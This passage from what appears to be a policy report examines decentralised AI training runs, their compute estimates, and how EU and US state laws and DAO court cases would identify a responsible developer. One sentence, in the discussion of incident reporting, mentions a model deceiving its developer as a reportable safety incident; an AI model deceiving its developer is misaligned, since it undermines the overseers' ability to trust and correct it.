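Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. BLOOM has two and a half times as many parameters as the larger Apertus model but used a sixteenth of the compute, because Apertus trained on about 40 times as much text.

These figures are rough. Avraham and colleagues measured total compute for Pluralis-8B at about a fifth above the rule of thumb. Epoch AI puts the largest internet runs before Covenant-72B at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The upper figure is presumably for Consilience, and it is twice the one in the table. If Epoch AI's figure is right, Covenant-72B did not set the compute record that Lidin and colleagues claim for it. A twofold error could also determine whether a run like Covenant-72B needed a licence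 under a 10²⁴ FLOP threshold.

Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University in 2024, is training a model that should pass 10²⁴ FLOP. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the model has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for any one token, a design known as a mixture of experts. The rule of thumb counts only the active parameters, so training on 18 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 535 billion would wrongly give 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the EU's threshold. Open Athena expected the main training to finish on 1 December 2026.

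A regulator would have little trouble finding a licensee for the projects that would need a licence first. All of Marin's full-time engineers work for Open Athena, a non-profit that could hold a licence. For Apertus, ETH Zurich could hold it. Marin's computing power is a donation from a foundation of Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, and his wife.

### DiLoCoX-107B

0G, a blockchain company, says it trained a model with 107 billion parameters over slow connections. CryptoDiffer's *0G Labs Begins Public Retrain of 107B Parameter AI Model* (2026) repeats the claim that this is the largest decentralised AI model on record. A regulator that took this at face value would think a model larger than Covenant-72B had been trained over the internet in 2025.

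In *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used only 160 GPUs in 20 servers, and they used software to slow the links between servers to 1 gigabit per second to imitate a poor connection. They trained for 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. Nothing in the paper suggests that outsiders supplied any of the machines.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 418*, pointed out that the developers had not disclosed the number of training tokens. If each step used a million tokens, the run would have used about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a twentieth of the compute used for INTELLECT-1.

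DiLoCoX's headline result was that it trained 357 times faster than the ordinary method on the same links. But the ordinary method processed only 10.4 tokens per second, so nobody would have used it. DiLoCoX processed 3,728, about one and a half times as many as CocktailSGD, an earlier compression method. At DiLoCoX's speed, processing the text that Covenant-72B trained on would take more than nine years. Its prediction error was also somewhat higher than the ordinary method's (4.20 against 3.90).

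0G concedes most of this in *DiLoCoX*, calling the run a proof of concept on simulated connections. The company says there are no weights to download yet and promises to publish them after retraining the model on more data. Clark concluded that the researchers had not strictly trained a full model of this size, but had made training at this scale less risky to attempt. That seems right to me about the engineering, and it gives a licensing authority no reason to count DiLoCoX-107B among the large runs.

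### Larger runs announced in 2026

Several teams on Bittensor, the network behind Covenant-72B, have announced bigger models. Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* that one team, Macrocosmos, has begun an early run of Orion 100B at over 65 percent of a data centre's efficiency. If Macrocosmos trains all 100 billion parameters on two trillion tokens, training will take 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Chutes, another Bittensor team, has demonstrated training a 176-billion-parameter model on four machines connected over the internet, according to Victor in another issue. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Is About To Break Its Own AI Record Again* reports that the run had completed about 140 steps and that the team planned to continue, potentially past a trillion tokens. Training on a trillion tokens would take just over 10²⁴ FLOP, but 140 steps would use only a small fraction of that.

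The trillion-parameter model planned for Subnet 3 would need 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it used all its parameters for every token and trained on as much text as Covenant-72B. Finishing in about four weeks, as planned, would require roughly 40 times Covenant-72B's average training speed.

Subnet 3 produced a model with 10 billion parameters that summer. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a 70-day competition that ended on 10 August 2026. Independent participants copied the current best model, trained it further on their own, and submitted the result. A challenger replaced the leader only if it predicted text measurably better. Challengers won 203 of the 2,163 contests.

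A compute threshold is hard to apply to such a competition. Counting only the winners' compute would leave out the work behind nine-tenths of the contests, but counting all of it would require records from every loser. The participants also trained separately, so each could claim to have made only a small change to somebody else's model.

### Growth and spare capacity

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in decentralised training projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The largest runs still used about a thousandth of the compute of leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Compute for leading models was growing about fivefold a year, so the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year if both trends held. Epoch AI calculated that decentralised projects would catch up at that rate in five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

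Better compression could support much of that growth. INTELLECT-1's machines sent 8 bits per weight. Sending 4 bits for only a quarter of the weights would allow a model eight times larger over the same connections. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to the model, so the compute would rise 64-fold. Exchanging results while the processors keep working could double the model's size and quadruple the compute. Together, these changes would take INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10²² FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁵, though each reduces quality somewhat and many of the methods are untested at scale or in combination.

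Epoch AI doubts that internet connections will limit the size of decentralised training runs, and asks instead how much hardware a network could attract. The world has AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s, and the largest data centres hold less than 2 percent of them. Many of the rest may sit idle for long periods, but a decentralised project could use only some of those.

Volunteers supplied Folding@home with a peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, according to Epoch AI, about twice the figure that Long uses. If training could use all of this computing power, 100 days would provide 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4 and twice the EU's threshold. At the 30 percent utilization that Epoch AI assumes for a large data centre, the total would be about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

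Paying participants can attract large investments in hardware, as Bitcoin has done. Epoch AI values the Bitcoin network's mining equipment and infrastructure at about $30 billion, enough to build a one-gigawatt data centre that could train a model using 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The comparison assumes that investors would find AI training as attractive as Bitcoin.

From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their present compute, and that the current growth rate could last three to six years. That period looks too long. At 20-fold growth a year, runs would reach 50 times their present compute in 1.3 years and 5,000 times in 2.8. Growth would therefore have to slow well before 2031, which strengthens Epoch AI's main conclusion that decentralised training is unlikely to match the frontier this decade.

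### How soon a pooled run could pass a threshold

A project can pass a fixed threshold without getting any closer to the frontier. Each contributor to Covenant-72B supplied about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 3.5 × 10²² FLOP over 100 days, judging by the batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues report. The table shows how many such contributors a 100-day run would need to reach each threshold, and how long after March 2026 a run would reach it if the record grew from Covenant-72B's level at each of two rates. The slower rate is the growth from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, eightfold in about 16 months, or roughly fivefold a year.

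| Threshold | Contributors for 100 days | At 20-fold yearly growth | At fivefold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 | 3 months | 5 months |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 290 | 1 year | 1.9 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2,900 | 1.8 years | 3.3 years |

Covenant-72B averaged 17 contributors per round, and a dozen more would have brought it to the lowest threshold. Epoch AI puts the same network's speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 13 times what these settings imply. At that speed, the run would have taken less than a week. Its rounds add up to about three months, so the lower estimate fits better.

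If pooled runs and leading models both grew fivefold, the pooled runs would never gain on the leading models. They would still pass 10²⁶ FLOP in the middle of 2029, when the largest models might use about 1,000 times as much compute. A law with a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP would then require a licence for runs that are tiny compared with the frontier.

Neither rate is a forecast. The 20-fold rate starts from the very small experiments of 2020, when a project could multiply its compute just by renting a few servers. The fivefold rate rests on two models from different companies. If Consilience really used 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the record did not grow between 2025 and March 2026. Pluralis-8B, which came after Covenant-72B, was far smaller. Both rates implied a run above 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of August 2026, but no team appears to have announced a finished one by then.

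### Whether these projects matter yet

Dean Ball set out the case against compute thresholds in autumn 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually covers start-ups and other small developers. If lawmakers raise the threshold to spare those developers, it misses smaller models that have become as capable as earlier, larger ones. Ball noted that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks.

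Decentralised training gives developers another way to avoid detection. Ball gave the example of a rule requiring data centres to identify any customer who uses enough compute to train a large model. A developer could split the run among three or four data centres and stay below the limit at each. He doubted that training would ever spread over millions of home computers, and did not know whether it would work across data centres with different owners. INTELLECT-1 soon showed that it could, at least for a small model.

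However, splitting a run does not change its total compute, so a licence that applies to the whole run would still cover it. The difficulty would be finding out about the run. A project that recruits strangers is easier to find because it has to advertise, and the figures in this section come largely from what developers published about themselves. Ball's argument applies better to a developer who quietly rents from several providers. He also warned that strict control could drive AI development underground, as with illegal drugs, and a licensing requirement would give today's open projects a reason to publish less.

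The researchers who spoke to Transformer for *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* saw no urgent problem. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a frontier model, even across several sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers could share information to catch a customer who splits a run among them. Secret sites would need large amounts of new fibre-optic cable, which is hard to hide. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, said the internet was too slow and unreliable for frontier training on ordinary computers.

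These arguments are convincing at the frontier, but less so for a threshold of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP. A cloud provider would hardly notice twenty-nine customers with eight chips each, and Pluralis-8B's contributors mostly used gaming or workstation cards, which nobody tracks as data-centre chips. A run at 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 23,000 chips of the kind Covenant-72B used, and the monitoring that Heim and Pilz describe would be more likely to detect them.

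Later work changed the arguments on both sides. Ball, who had criticised thresholds, joined Ramakrishnan in 2025 to propose an alternative, the test of $1 billion in yearly spending, which would exempt every pooled project so far. In its December analysis, Epoch AI kept Erdil's conclusion but largely dropped his reason. It expects a shortage of hardware, rather than slow connections, to hold these projects back. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) thought Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but seemed a little dated by 2026.

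Transformer's article made one exception, for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from scored answers. The machines exchange updates less often than in ordinary training, so the work is easier to spread out. INTELLECT-2 has since confirmed this. Epoch AI reports that the scattered machines producing its practice answers used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the weights. The rule of thumb for training compute leaves those answers out, so a regulator using it would miss most of the compute in such a run.

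## How European and American law defines the developer

None of the laws that use these compute thresholds creates an entity licence. The EU's AI Act and the statutes of California, New York and Illinois impose duties on developers, such as publishing documents and reporting incidents. Developers do not need permission to start training, so authorities have none to withdraw. But each law must define the developer, and a group without a clear legal form causes the same trouble under these laws as it would under a licence. Lawmakers who wanted a licensing scheme would probably start from these definitions.

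### Who can be a provider in the EU

The AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a model. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The definition covers free releases as well as paid ones.

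The definition of a provider clearly excludes most contributors to a pooled run. Someone who lent a server to INTELLECT-1 did not release the model under their own name, whereas Prime Intellect did. An individual can be a provider, so a person who released a model alone under their own name would be covered even without a company.

It is less clear whether "other body" includes a group without legal personality, such as BigScience. Article 3 restricts authorised representatives, importers and distributors to natural or legal persons, so the longer phrase for providers presumably covers more than those. The EU's data protection regulation uses the same phrase to define who controls personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, reads it as including a group of individuals. In January 2024 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the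 office publishing Belgium's official gazette could be a controller even though it lacked legal personality.

On a narrower reading, "other body" covers only the remaining kinds of public body, because it follows "public authority, agency". The Belgian office was part of the state. *Recital 23* in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu) applies the Act to the EU's own institutions, bodies, offices and agencies when they act as providers.

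The wider reading fits the wording better, but its practical value is limited. The Commission could name BigScience in a decision, but it would still need someone who could pay a fine. In competition law, the Commission solves this problem by finding that a business made up of several companies broke the rules, then addressing the fine to particular companies within it. To do the same with BigScience, it would have had to choose among Hugging Face, public research bodies and over a thousand individuals.

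A provider must also supply the model "in the course of a commercial activity", though the model can be free of charge. According to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, a non-profit can act commercially, depending on factors such as how regularly it supplies a product and what it intends. Occasional supply by hobbyists normally does not count as commercial. The AI Act's preamble also exempts from model providers' duties people who develop models for non-professional or scientific research purposes.

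EleutherAI's founders could have relied on both points in 2020, when they considered the group a hobby project. Covenant AI would have a much weaker case, because it is a company that worked on a network that pays tokens for training.

### The coordinator as provider

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) appeared on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the providers' duties took effect. Under the guidelines, if a consortium puts a model on the EU market, the provider is usually its coordinator but may be the consortium itself, which the Commission assesses case by case. A website that only hosts somebody else's model does not become its provider.

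The Commission accepts that a consortium can itself be a provider. Since many consortia have no legal personality, it seems to favour the wider reading of "other body". The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Under the usual rule, Charles University would be the provider of OpenEuroLLM's models, and Covenant AI the provider of Covenant-72B. BigScience is harder to classify because published accounts disagree about whether Hugging Face or BigScience itself coordinated the work. The guidelines do not define a coordinator. Charles University is named coordinator under a grant agreement, while Covenant AI chose the data and learning rates but had no contract with most contributors. A regulator could reasonably treat both as coordinators, but they have very different powers over their contributors.

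The rule resembles a licence issued to the lead partner, except that it does not require the lead to have a written right to stop the training run. Charles University could therefore owe duties that only another partner can carry out. The university's current models are too small for this to matter much. EUROPA, the consortium led by Domyn, plans a model large enough to trigger the Act's strictest duties. Domyn would then need its partners to agree in advance to give it test results, incident reports and access to the machines.

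A project can also try to keep its model out of the EU. If the developers clearly exclude distribution and use there, but a company still builds the model into a product for the European market, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. An internet project could easily attach such a notice to its weights. European businesses that used the model would then take on duties concerning training they had not seen.

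### Research and open-source releases

The AI Act covers only some of the models that a provider releases. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. PYMNTS notes that a model limited to transcribing speech would not qualify because it is too specialised.

The consultation draft had proposed 10²² FLOP. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes several changes in the Commission's position between the draft and the final guidelines. The higher final threshold happens to exempt INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B, whose training compute falls between the two figures. Covenant-72B and the larger Apertus model exceed both.

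The Act does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Both exclusions depend on the activity, so universities are not automatically exempt and companies can qualify too. ETH Zurich and EPFL could use the second exclusion while they were experimenting with Apertus. Once a consortium publishes weights under a copyright licence that allows business use, it can hardly claim that research is the model's only purpose.

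A different exemption covers free and open-source models. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) reports that the guidelines clarify who qualifies. The developer must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish its weights along with information on its architecture and use. The developer must not charge for the model or otherwise make money from it.

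The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists four main duties for a provider of an ordinary general-purpose model. The provider must prepare technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and information for companies that build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The open-source exemption removes only the first two duties.

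Covenant AI could probably meet the remaining duties for Covenant-72B, because it prepared all the training text itself. If participants in a competition chose their own text, the organiser would need their help to write an accurate summary of it.

Researchers cannot easily use both exemptions. If they restrict a model to non-commercial research, they strengthen the argument that it falls outside the Act altogether. But under the guidelines, a copyright licence with that restriction does not count as open-source. If the Commission rejected the research argument, the researchers would have to meet all four duties.

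Payment in tokens is another difficulty. The guidelines focus on money that developers make from users, for example by charging for access or requiring them to buy support. The Bittensor network paid Covenant AI's subnets newly created tokens while the model was still in training, and anyone could later download the weights for free. The company had a financial interest in the model without selling it to users. The Act has no rule for this arrangement, so the Commission could argue either way.

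### Models above 10²⁵ FLOP

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act classes such a model as posing systemic risk, and the open-source exemption no longer applies. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

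The presumption of systemic risk can be wrong, and a provider may argue that its model is an exception despite the compute used to train it. A decentralised project that had just passed 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2026 would have a decent argument, because the leading companies have used far more. In the meantime, it would have to notify the Commission and prepare to comply. The Commission can also class a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable.

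PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the threshold or the provider expects it to. The notice must include the estimated compute and the method of calculation. The Commission treats the large pre-training run as the start of a model's life, so systemic-risk work should begin before release.

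The Act's preamble justifies this early notice on the grounds that training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computing power in advance. This describes OpenAI fairly well, but Covenant AI did not know how many contributors would join. The organiser of a larger run could report its target at the start but might never reach it. If it waited until the total was certain, it might not give notice until shortly before training ended.

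A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing the model on the market, unless it qualifies for the open-source exemption. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and cooperates with the AI Office. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why.

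The representative must be a natural or legal person and accept a written mandate. A company like Covenant AI could sign one. A group without legal personality would need a member willing to sign for everyone, and the Act does not specify which member. Only providers established outside the EU need a representative, and it is unclear where a scattered group is "established".

### People who modify a model

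Open weights let one group continue another's training. According to a quotation in PYMNTS, the Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the guidelines' rough test, a change is significant if it used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

A third of Covenant-72B's training compute is about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or what the whole shared run used in a month. For the larger Apertus model, a third is about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a volunteer group could continue training that model with four times the compute of Covenant-72B and stay below the threshold. If the modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ FLOP for ordinary models and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic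 risk.

A series of small modifications could add up to a large one. If ten groups take turns and each adds 30 percent to the compute used so far, the total rises nearly 14-fold (1.3¹⁰), yet no group has passed the one-third threshold. The competition on Bittensor's Subnet 3 worked in a similar way, with each participant training the leading model a little further. If such a competition ever produced a dangerous model, the Commission would need to argue either that the one-third test is only indicative or that whoever organises the competition is the coordinator of a single model.

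### What the Commission can enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties of model providers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require access to it, including its source code. It can also request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

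VdA's *AI Act User Friendly Version* gives the Act's highest fines as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover. These apply mainly to prohibited uses of AI. A model provider can be fined at most €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. A volunteer group with no turnover could therefore in theory be fined up to €15 million, though the Commission must keep any fine proportionate.

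The power to order a recall has little effect on weights that people have already downloaded. Article 3 defines the recall of an AI system as returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use, but does not separately define the recall of a model.

None of these powers expressly allows the Commission to stop a training run. It would have to justify an order to pause as a way of reducing a systemic risk, and the organiser could argue that unreleased research falls outside the Act. An entity licence would avoid that argument because it would apply from the first training step.

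### Who is a "person" in three American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. No pooled project has come near this threshold.

California approved SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

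Each law applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained such a model or initiated its training. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) does not define "person". California's diesel fuel tax defines the word broadly, to include any other "group or combination acting as a unit" (Public.Law, *Revenue and Taxation Code section 60008*). A defendant could argue that the legislature knew how to include informal groups and chose not to in SB 53. The state could reply that "person" often includes associations, and that SB 53 tells courts to interpret the statute liberally.

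The definition in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers individuals, companies, partnerships, associations, committees and "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses almost the same list. Before it incorporated, EleutherAI would easily have qualified as an association or a group acting in concert, since its members chose a common goal and worked on it together.

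Contributors to a permissionless run are harder to classify. They train the same model under the same rules, which suggests a common plan. But on Covenant-72B they competed for about 20 places per round, may never have spoken to each other and could leave at any time. A court might compare them to a company's suppliers rather than to members of a group.

The three laws also differ on who must have used the computing power. In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold. A contributor with one server clearly does not meet this test. Covenant AI owned little of the hardware behind Covenant-72B, so it could argue that the contributors used the compute, but a court could find that the company used their machines to train its model. In Illinois, a person only has to train the model, or initiate the training,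 using enough compute. That wording fits an organiser better because the organiser starts the run regardless of who owns the machines.

The word "initiated" also helps identify the developer when an organiser leaves. If Covenant AI started a run and abandoned it halfway, the company might remain a frontier developer in all three states, and whoever finished the training could become one too. Under the earlier RAISE bill, as published on the New York State Senate website, a person who received full intellectual property rights in a model took over the large developer's duties. The amended Act has no such rule, although a large developer must file a new disclosure statement when ownership changes.

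New York's law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. That is easy to check for a company with one data centre. A pooled training run with thousands of contributors would probably include some in New York, and a single server in Brooklyn might be enough for the model to count as partly developed there. SB 53 contains no comparable clause.

### Revenue tests and universities

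All three states reserve their heaviest duties for a "large frontier developer", one whose gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are persons who control the developer, are under its control or share a controller with it. A large developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of its assessments of risks from using its models internally. In Illinois it must also pay for an independent audit every year from 2028.

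Revenue is a poor guide to the risk from a training run on pooled compute. The developer does not have to pay for the compute, so it could train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP with hardly any income. A company that lends it chips is not an affiliate unless it also controls the developer, so CoreWeave's revenue would not have counted towards EleutherAI's. A group formed for a single run would have had no revenue in the previous year.

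The laws leave unclear whose revenue counts when the developer is a group acting in concert. If a large company were a member, New York could argue that the company's revenue belonged to the group. The members could answer that the group has no revenue of its own and that none of them controls it.

The revenue does not have to come from AI, so a university could pass $500 million through hospital income and tuition fees. Stanford, whose annual budget is several billion dollars, could owe the same duties in California as Google does if it trained a model above the threshold. Open Athena, the non-profit that employs Marin's engineers, would probably owe far fewer duties for the same model, provided that Stanford did not control the non-profit.

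Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that New York, unlike California, has an academic exemption. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities and research institutions that shares a supercomputer.

The exemption is narrow for an international project. New York University could use it, but ETH Zurich and Stanford could not. If New York University joined a project with a start-up and some volunteers, its membership would not exempt them. A regulator would also have to decide whether releasing a finished chatbot to the public still counted as academic research.

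Illinois has no university exemption, but the list in its definition of "person" ends with "nongovernmental" organisations. A public university might therefore argue that the law does not cover it, although it may also be a corporation, which the definition lists. The same question could arise for the University of California, where SB 53 envisages a public computing cluster if the state funds one. The California Legislature did not address whether the university would be a frontier developer if its researchers used the cluster for a very large training run.

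### What a group without revenue would still owe

A small frontier developer has some duties in every state. This table shows the duties a group with no revenue would have if it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a short report when it releases the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
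| Report an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Yes | Not in this law | Yes |
| Face the law's main civil penalty | No | No | No |

The report required at release would take an afternoon to write. It must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. A model card can contain all of this, and EleutherAI and BigScience published similar information without any legal duty. Only a large developer must also include its risk assessments.

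Incident reporting would be harder for volunteers. "Critical safety incidents" include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. They also include a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes that harm materially more likely. Someone would have to watch for reports and recognise an incident, and the group would have to decide who notifies the state. New York's 72-hour deadline would leave little time for the kind of consensus process BigScience used.

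Theft of the weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Only large developers must also cover the security of unreleased weights in their published plans. A poor group could therefore give the full weights to thousands of contributors during training without breaking these rules. The EU would require adequate protection for a model trained with one-tenth of that compute, whatever the provider's income.

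The rules that protect employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents would protect few people in a volunteer group, because most volunteers are not employees. A member who found a dangerous ability in the model and told the authorities could lose access to the project's servers and have no claim under these rules.

In California, New York and Illinois, the main civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois. If a small group failed to file a required incident report, the attorney general could not seek these penalties. The attorney general might sue under a general law against unlawful business practices, but a volunteer project could deny that it was a business.

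New York and Illinois come closest to registration by requiring disclosure statements. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has filed a statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement names the developer's main owners and three contacts for officials. Developers renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. Neither law gives the state an express power to refuse a complete statement or suspend it, so the requirement falls well short of an entity licence.

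The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. It applies to "any person" who develops a "large frontier model" without the statement the section requires, but neither law defines "large frontier model". The most natural reading is that the penalty covers only large developers, because no one else has to file. The kind of network Pluralis wants would also have difficulty listing its owners, because people would trade ownership of a model from day to day.

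The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may become dangerous enough to need new legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year. It must consult academics, the open-source community and others, and consider whether outsiders can check who is covered. To address pooled training runs, the department could usefully recommend Illinois's wording on compute and New York's wording on groups.

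### A run like Covenant-72B past 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose Covenant AI organised two more runs in the same way, the first with 21 times the compute of Covenant-72B and the second with 210 times. Suppose also that it published the weights for any use, had no office in the EU and had revenue below $500 million. Its likely position under each law would be as follows.

| Law | Just above 10²⁵ FLOP | Just above 10²⁶ FLOP | Unclear points |
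|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covenant AI, as coordinator and provider, with systemic-risk duties | The same | Who is the provider if the company leaves and nobody replaces it |
| SB 53 (California) | Nobody | Covenant AI, as a small frontier developer | Whether an informal group is a "person", and who "used" the compute |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Nobody | Covenant AI, or possibly a group including contributors, if part of the work is in New York | Whether paid strangers act in concert, who "used" the compute and whose revenue counts |
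| SB 315 (Illinois) | Nobody | Covenant AI, because it initiated the training | Whether paid strangers act in concert, and whose revenue counts |

EU law would require substantial work from the company for the smaller run. The company would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of expecting to cross 10²⁵ FLOP. It could test checkpoints for dangerous abilities during the run, since it would have the full weights and control the data. It would need a representative in the EU before release.

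Covenant AI would struggle most with security. The Act requires adequate protection for a systemic-risk model and its physical infrastructure. A run of this size would need around 290 contributors like those on Covenant-72B, each holding a complete copy of the model on machines the company had never seen. Covenant AI could check contributors' identities, or adopt a system like Pluralis's that divides the model, but it could not meet the duty just by securing its own servers. It might argue that there is no point in protecting weights it plans to publish. That argument would be fair for the final model once the tests were complete, but not for untested checkpoints.

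Passing 10²⁶ FLOP would change nothing for the company in the EU. In the United States, the company currently has no duties under these laws, but above that threshold it would have to publish a short report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements. It would not face the main civil penalties. The larger run might have 2,900 contributors, and New York could probably find at least one of them in the state.

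If Covenant AI left before the model was finished, as it left Bittensor after Covenant-72B, a new organiser might finish the model and release it under its own name. The new organiser would then be the provider in the EU. In the three states, it would have the reporting duties that apply at release, because those fall on a frontier developer that deploys a model. Covenant AI could argue that the finished model was no longer one of "its" models, so it had no incidents to report.

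The contributors might also finish the run with no organiser, using a validator chosen by the network's rules. In the EU, the Commission could name the collaboration itself as the provider, if the term "other body" covers it. New York and Illinois could treat the contributors as a group acting in concert. California would have to persuade a court that they were a "person". Even if these arguments succeeded, the authorities would still need to serve legal documents on people they knew only by cryptographic keys, and find someone they could compel to comply.

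## Court cases against groups without a legal form

American courts have already had to decide how to serve papers on anonymous groups and which members must obey the court. The cases concern projects built on blockchains, which are public records of transactions shared by many independent computers. Many of these projects belong to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that makes decisions by votes recorded on a blockchain and often never incorporates. Members get votes by holding tokens, which they can often buy without giving the other members their names.

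Courts have applied two older legal categories to DAOs. If a DAO is an unincorporated association, a court can hear a case against the group as a whole. If it is a general partnership, the members may also have to pay its debts out of their own money.

### Ooki DAO

In 2019, the company bZeroX launched a trading platform called the bZx Protocol. Users put up cryptocurrency as collateral and bet borrowed money on the prices of other currencies. The company charged fees and held administrator keys that let it change the software, suspend trading and direct payments to users. People who lent cryptocurrency to the platform received interest and voting tokens. In August 2021, the company handed control to the token holders as a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO). The DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, ran the platform in the same way and kept collecting fees.

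The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, alleged that the founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, had expected the change to protect the platform from regulators. The agency settled with the founders and the company in September 2022 and sued the DAO at the same time. The CFTC could find nobody to accept the court papers, so it posted them in the help chat box on the DAO's website and in its online forum, according to Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment*. Judge William Orrick ruled in December 2022 that this was a valid way to serve the DAO and that the DAO knew about the lawsuit.

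The law that the CFTC enforces applies to any "person", which includes associations. In California, an unincorporated association is a group of two or more persons who have joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), four outside parties, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, filed briefs on whether a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) could be such an association. Judge Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that Ooki DAO met both the Californian and the federal definition, assuming the CFTC's allegations were true. The token holders voted to control the keys that controlled the platform.

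Nobody appeared for the DAO, so Orrick entered a default judgment on 8 June 2023. He ordered the DAO to stop breaking the law, take down its website and pay $643,542, which was $214,514 for each of three violations. The order also applied to outside companies that provided the DAO with web hosting or domain names (CFTC, 2023). Orrick thought removing the website might be the only way to make the ban effective.

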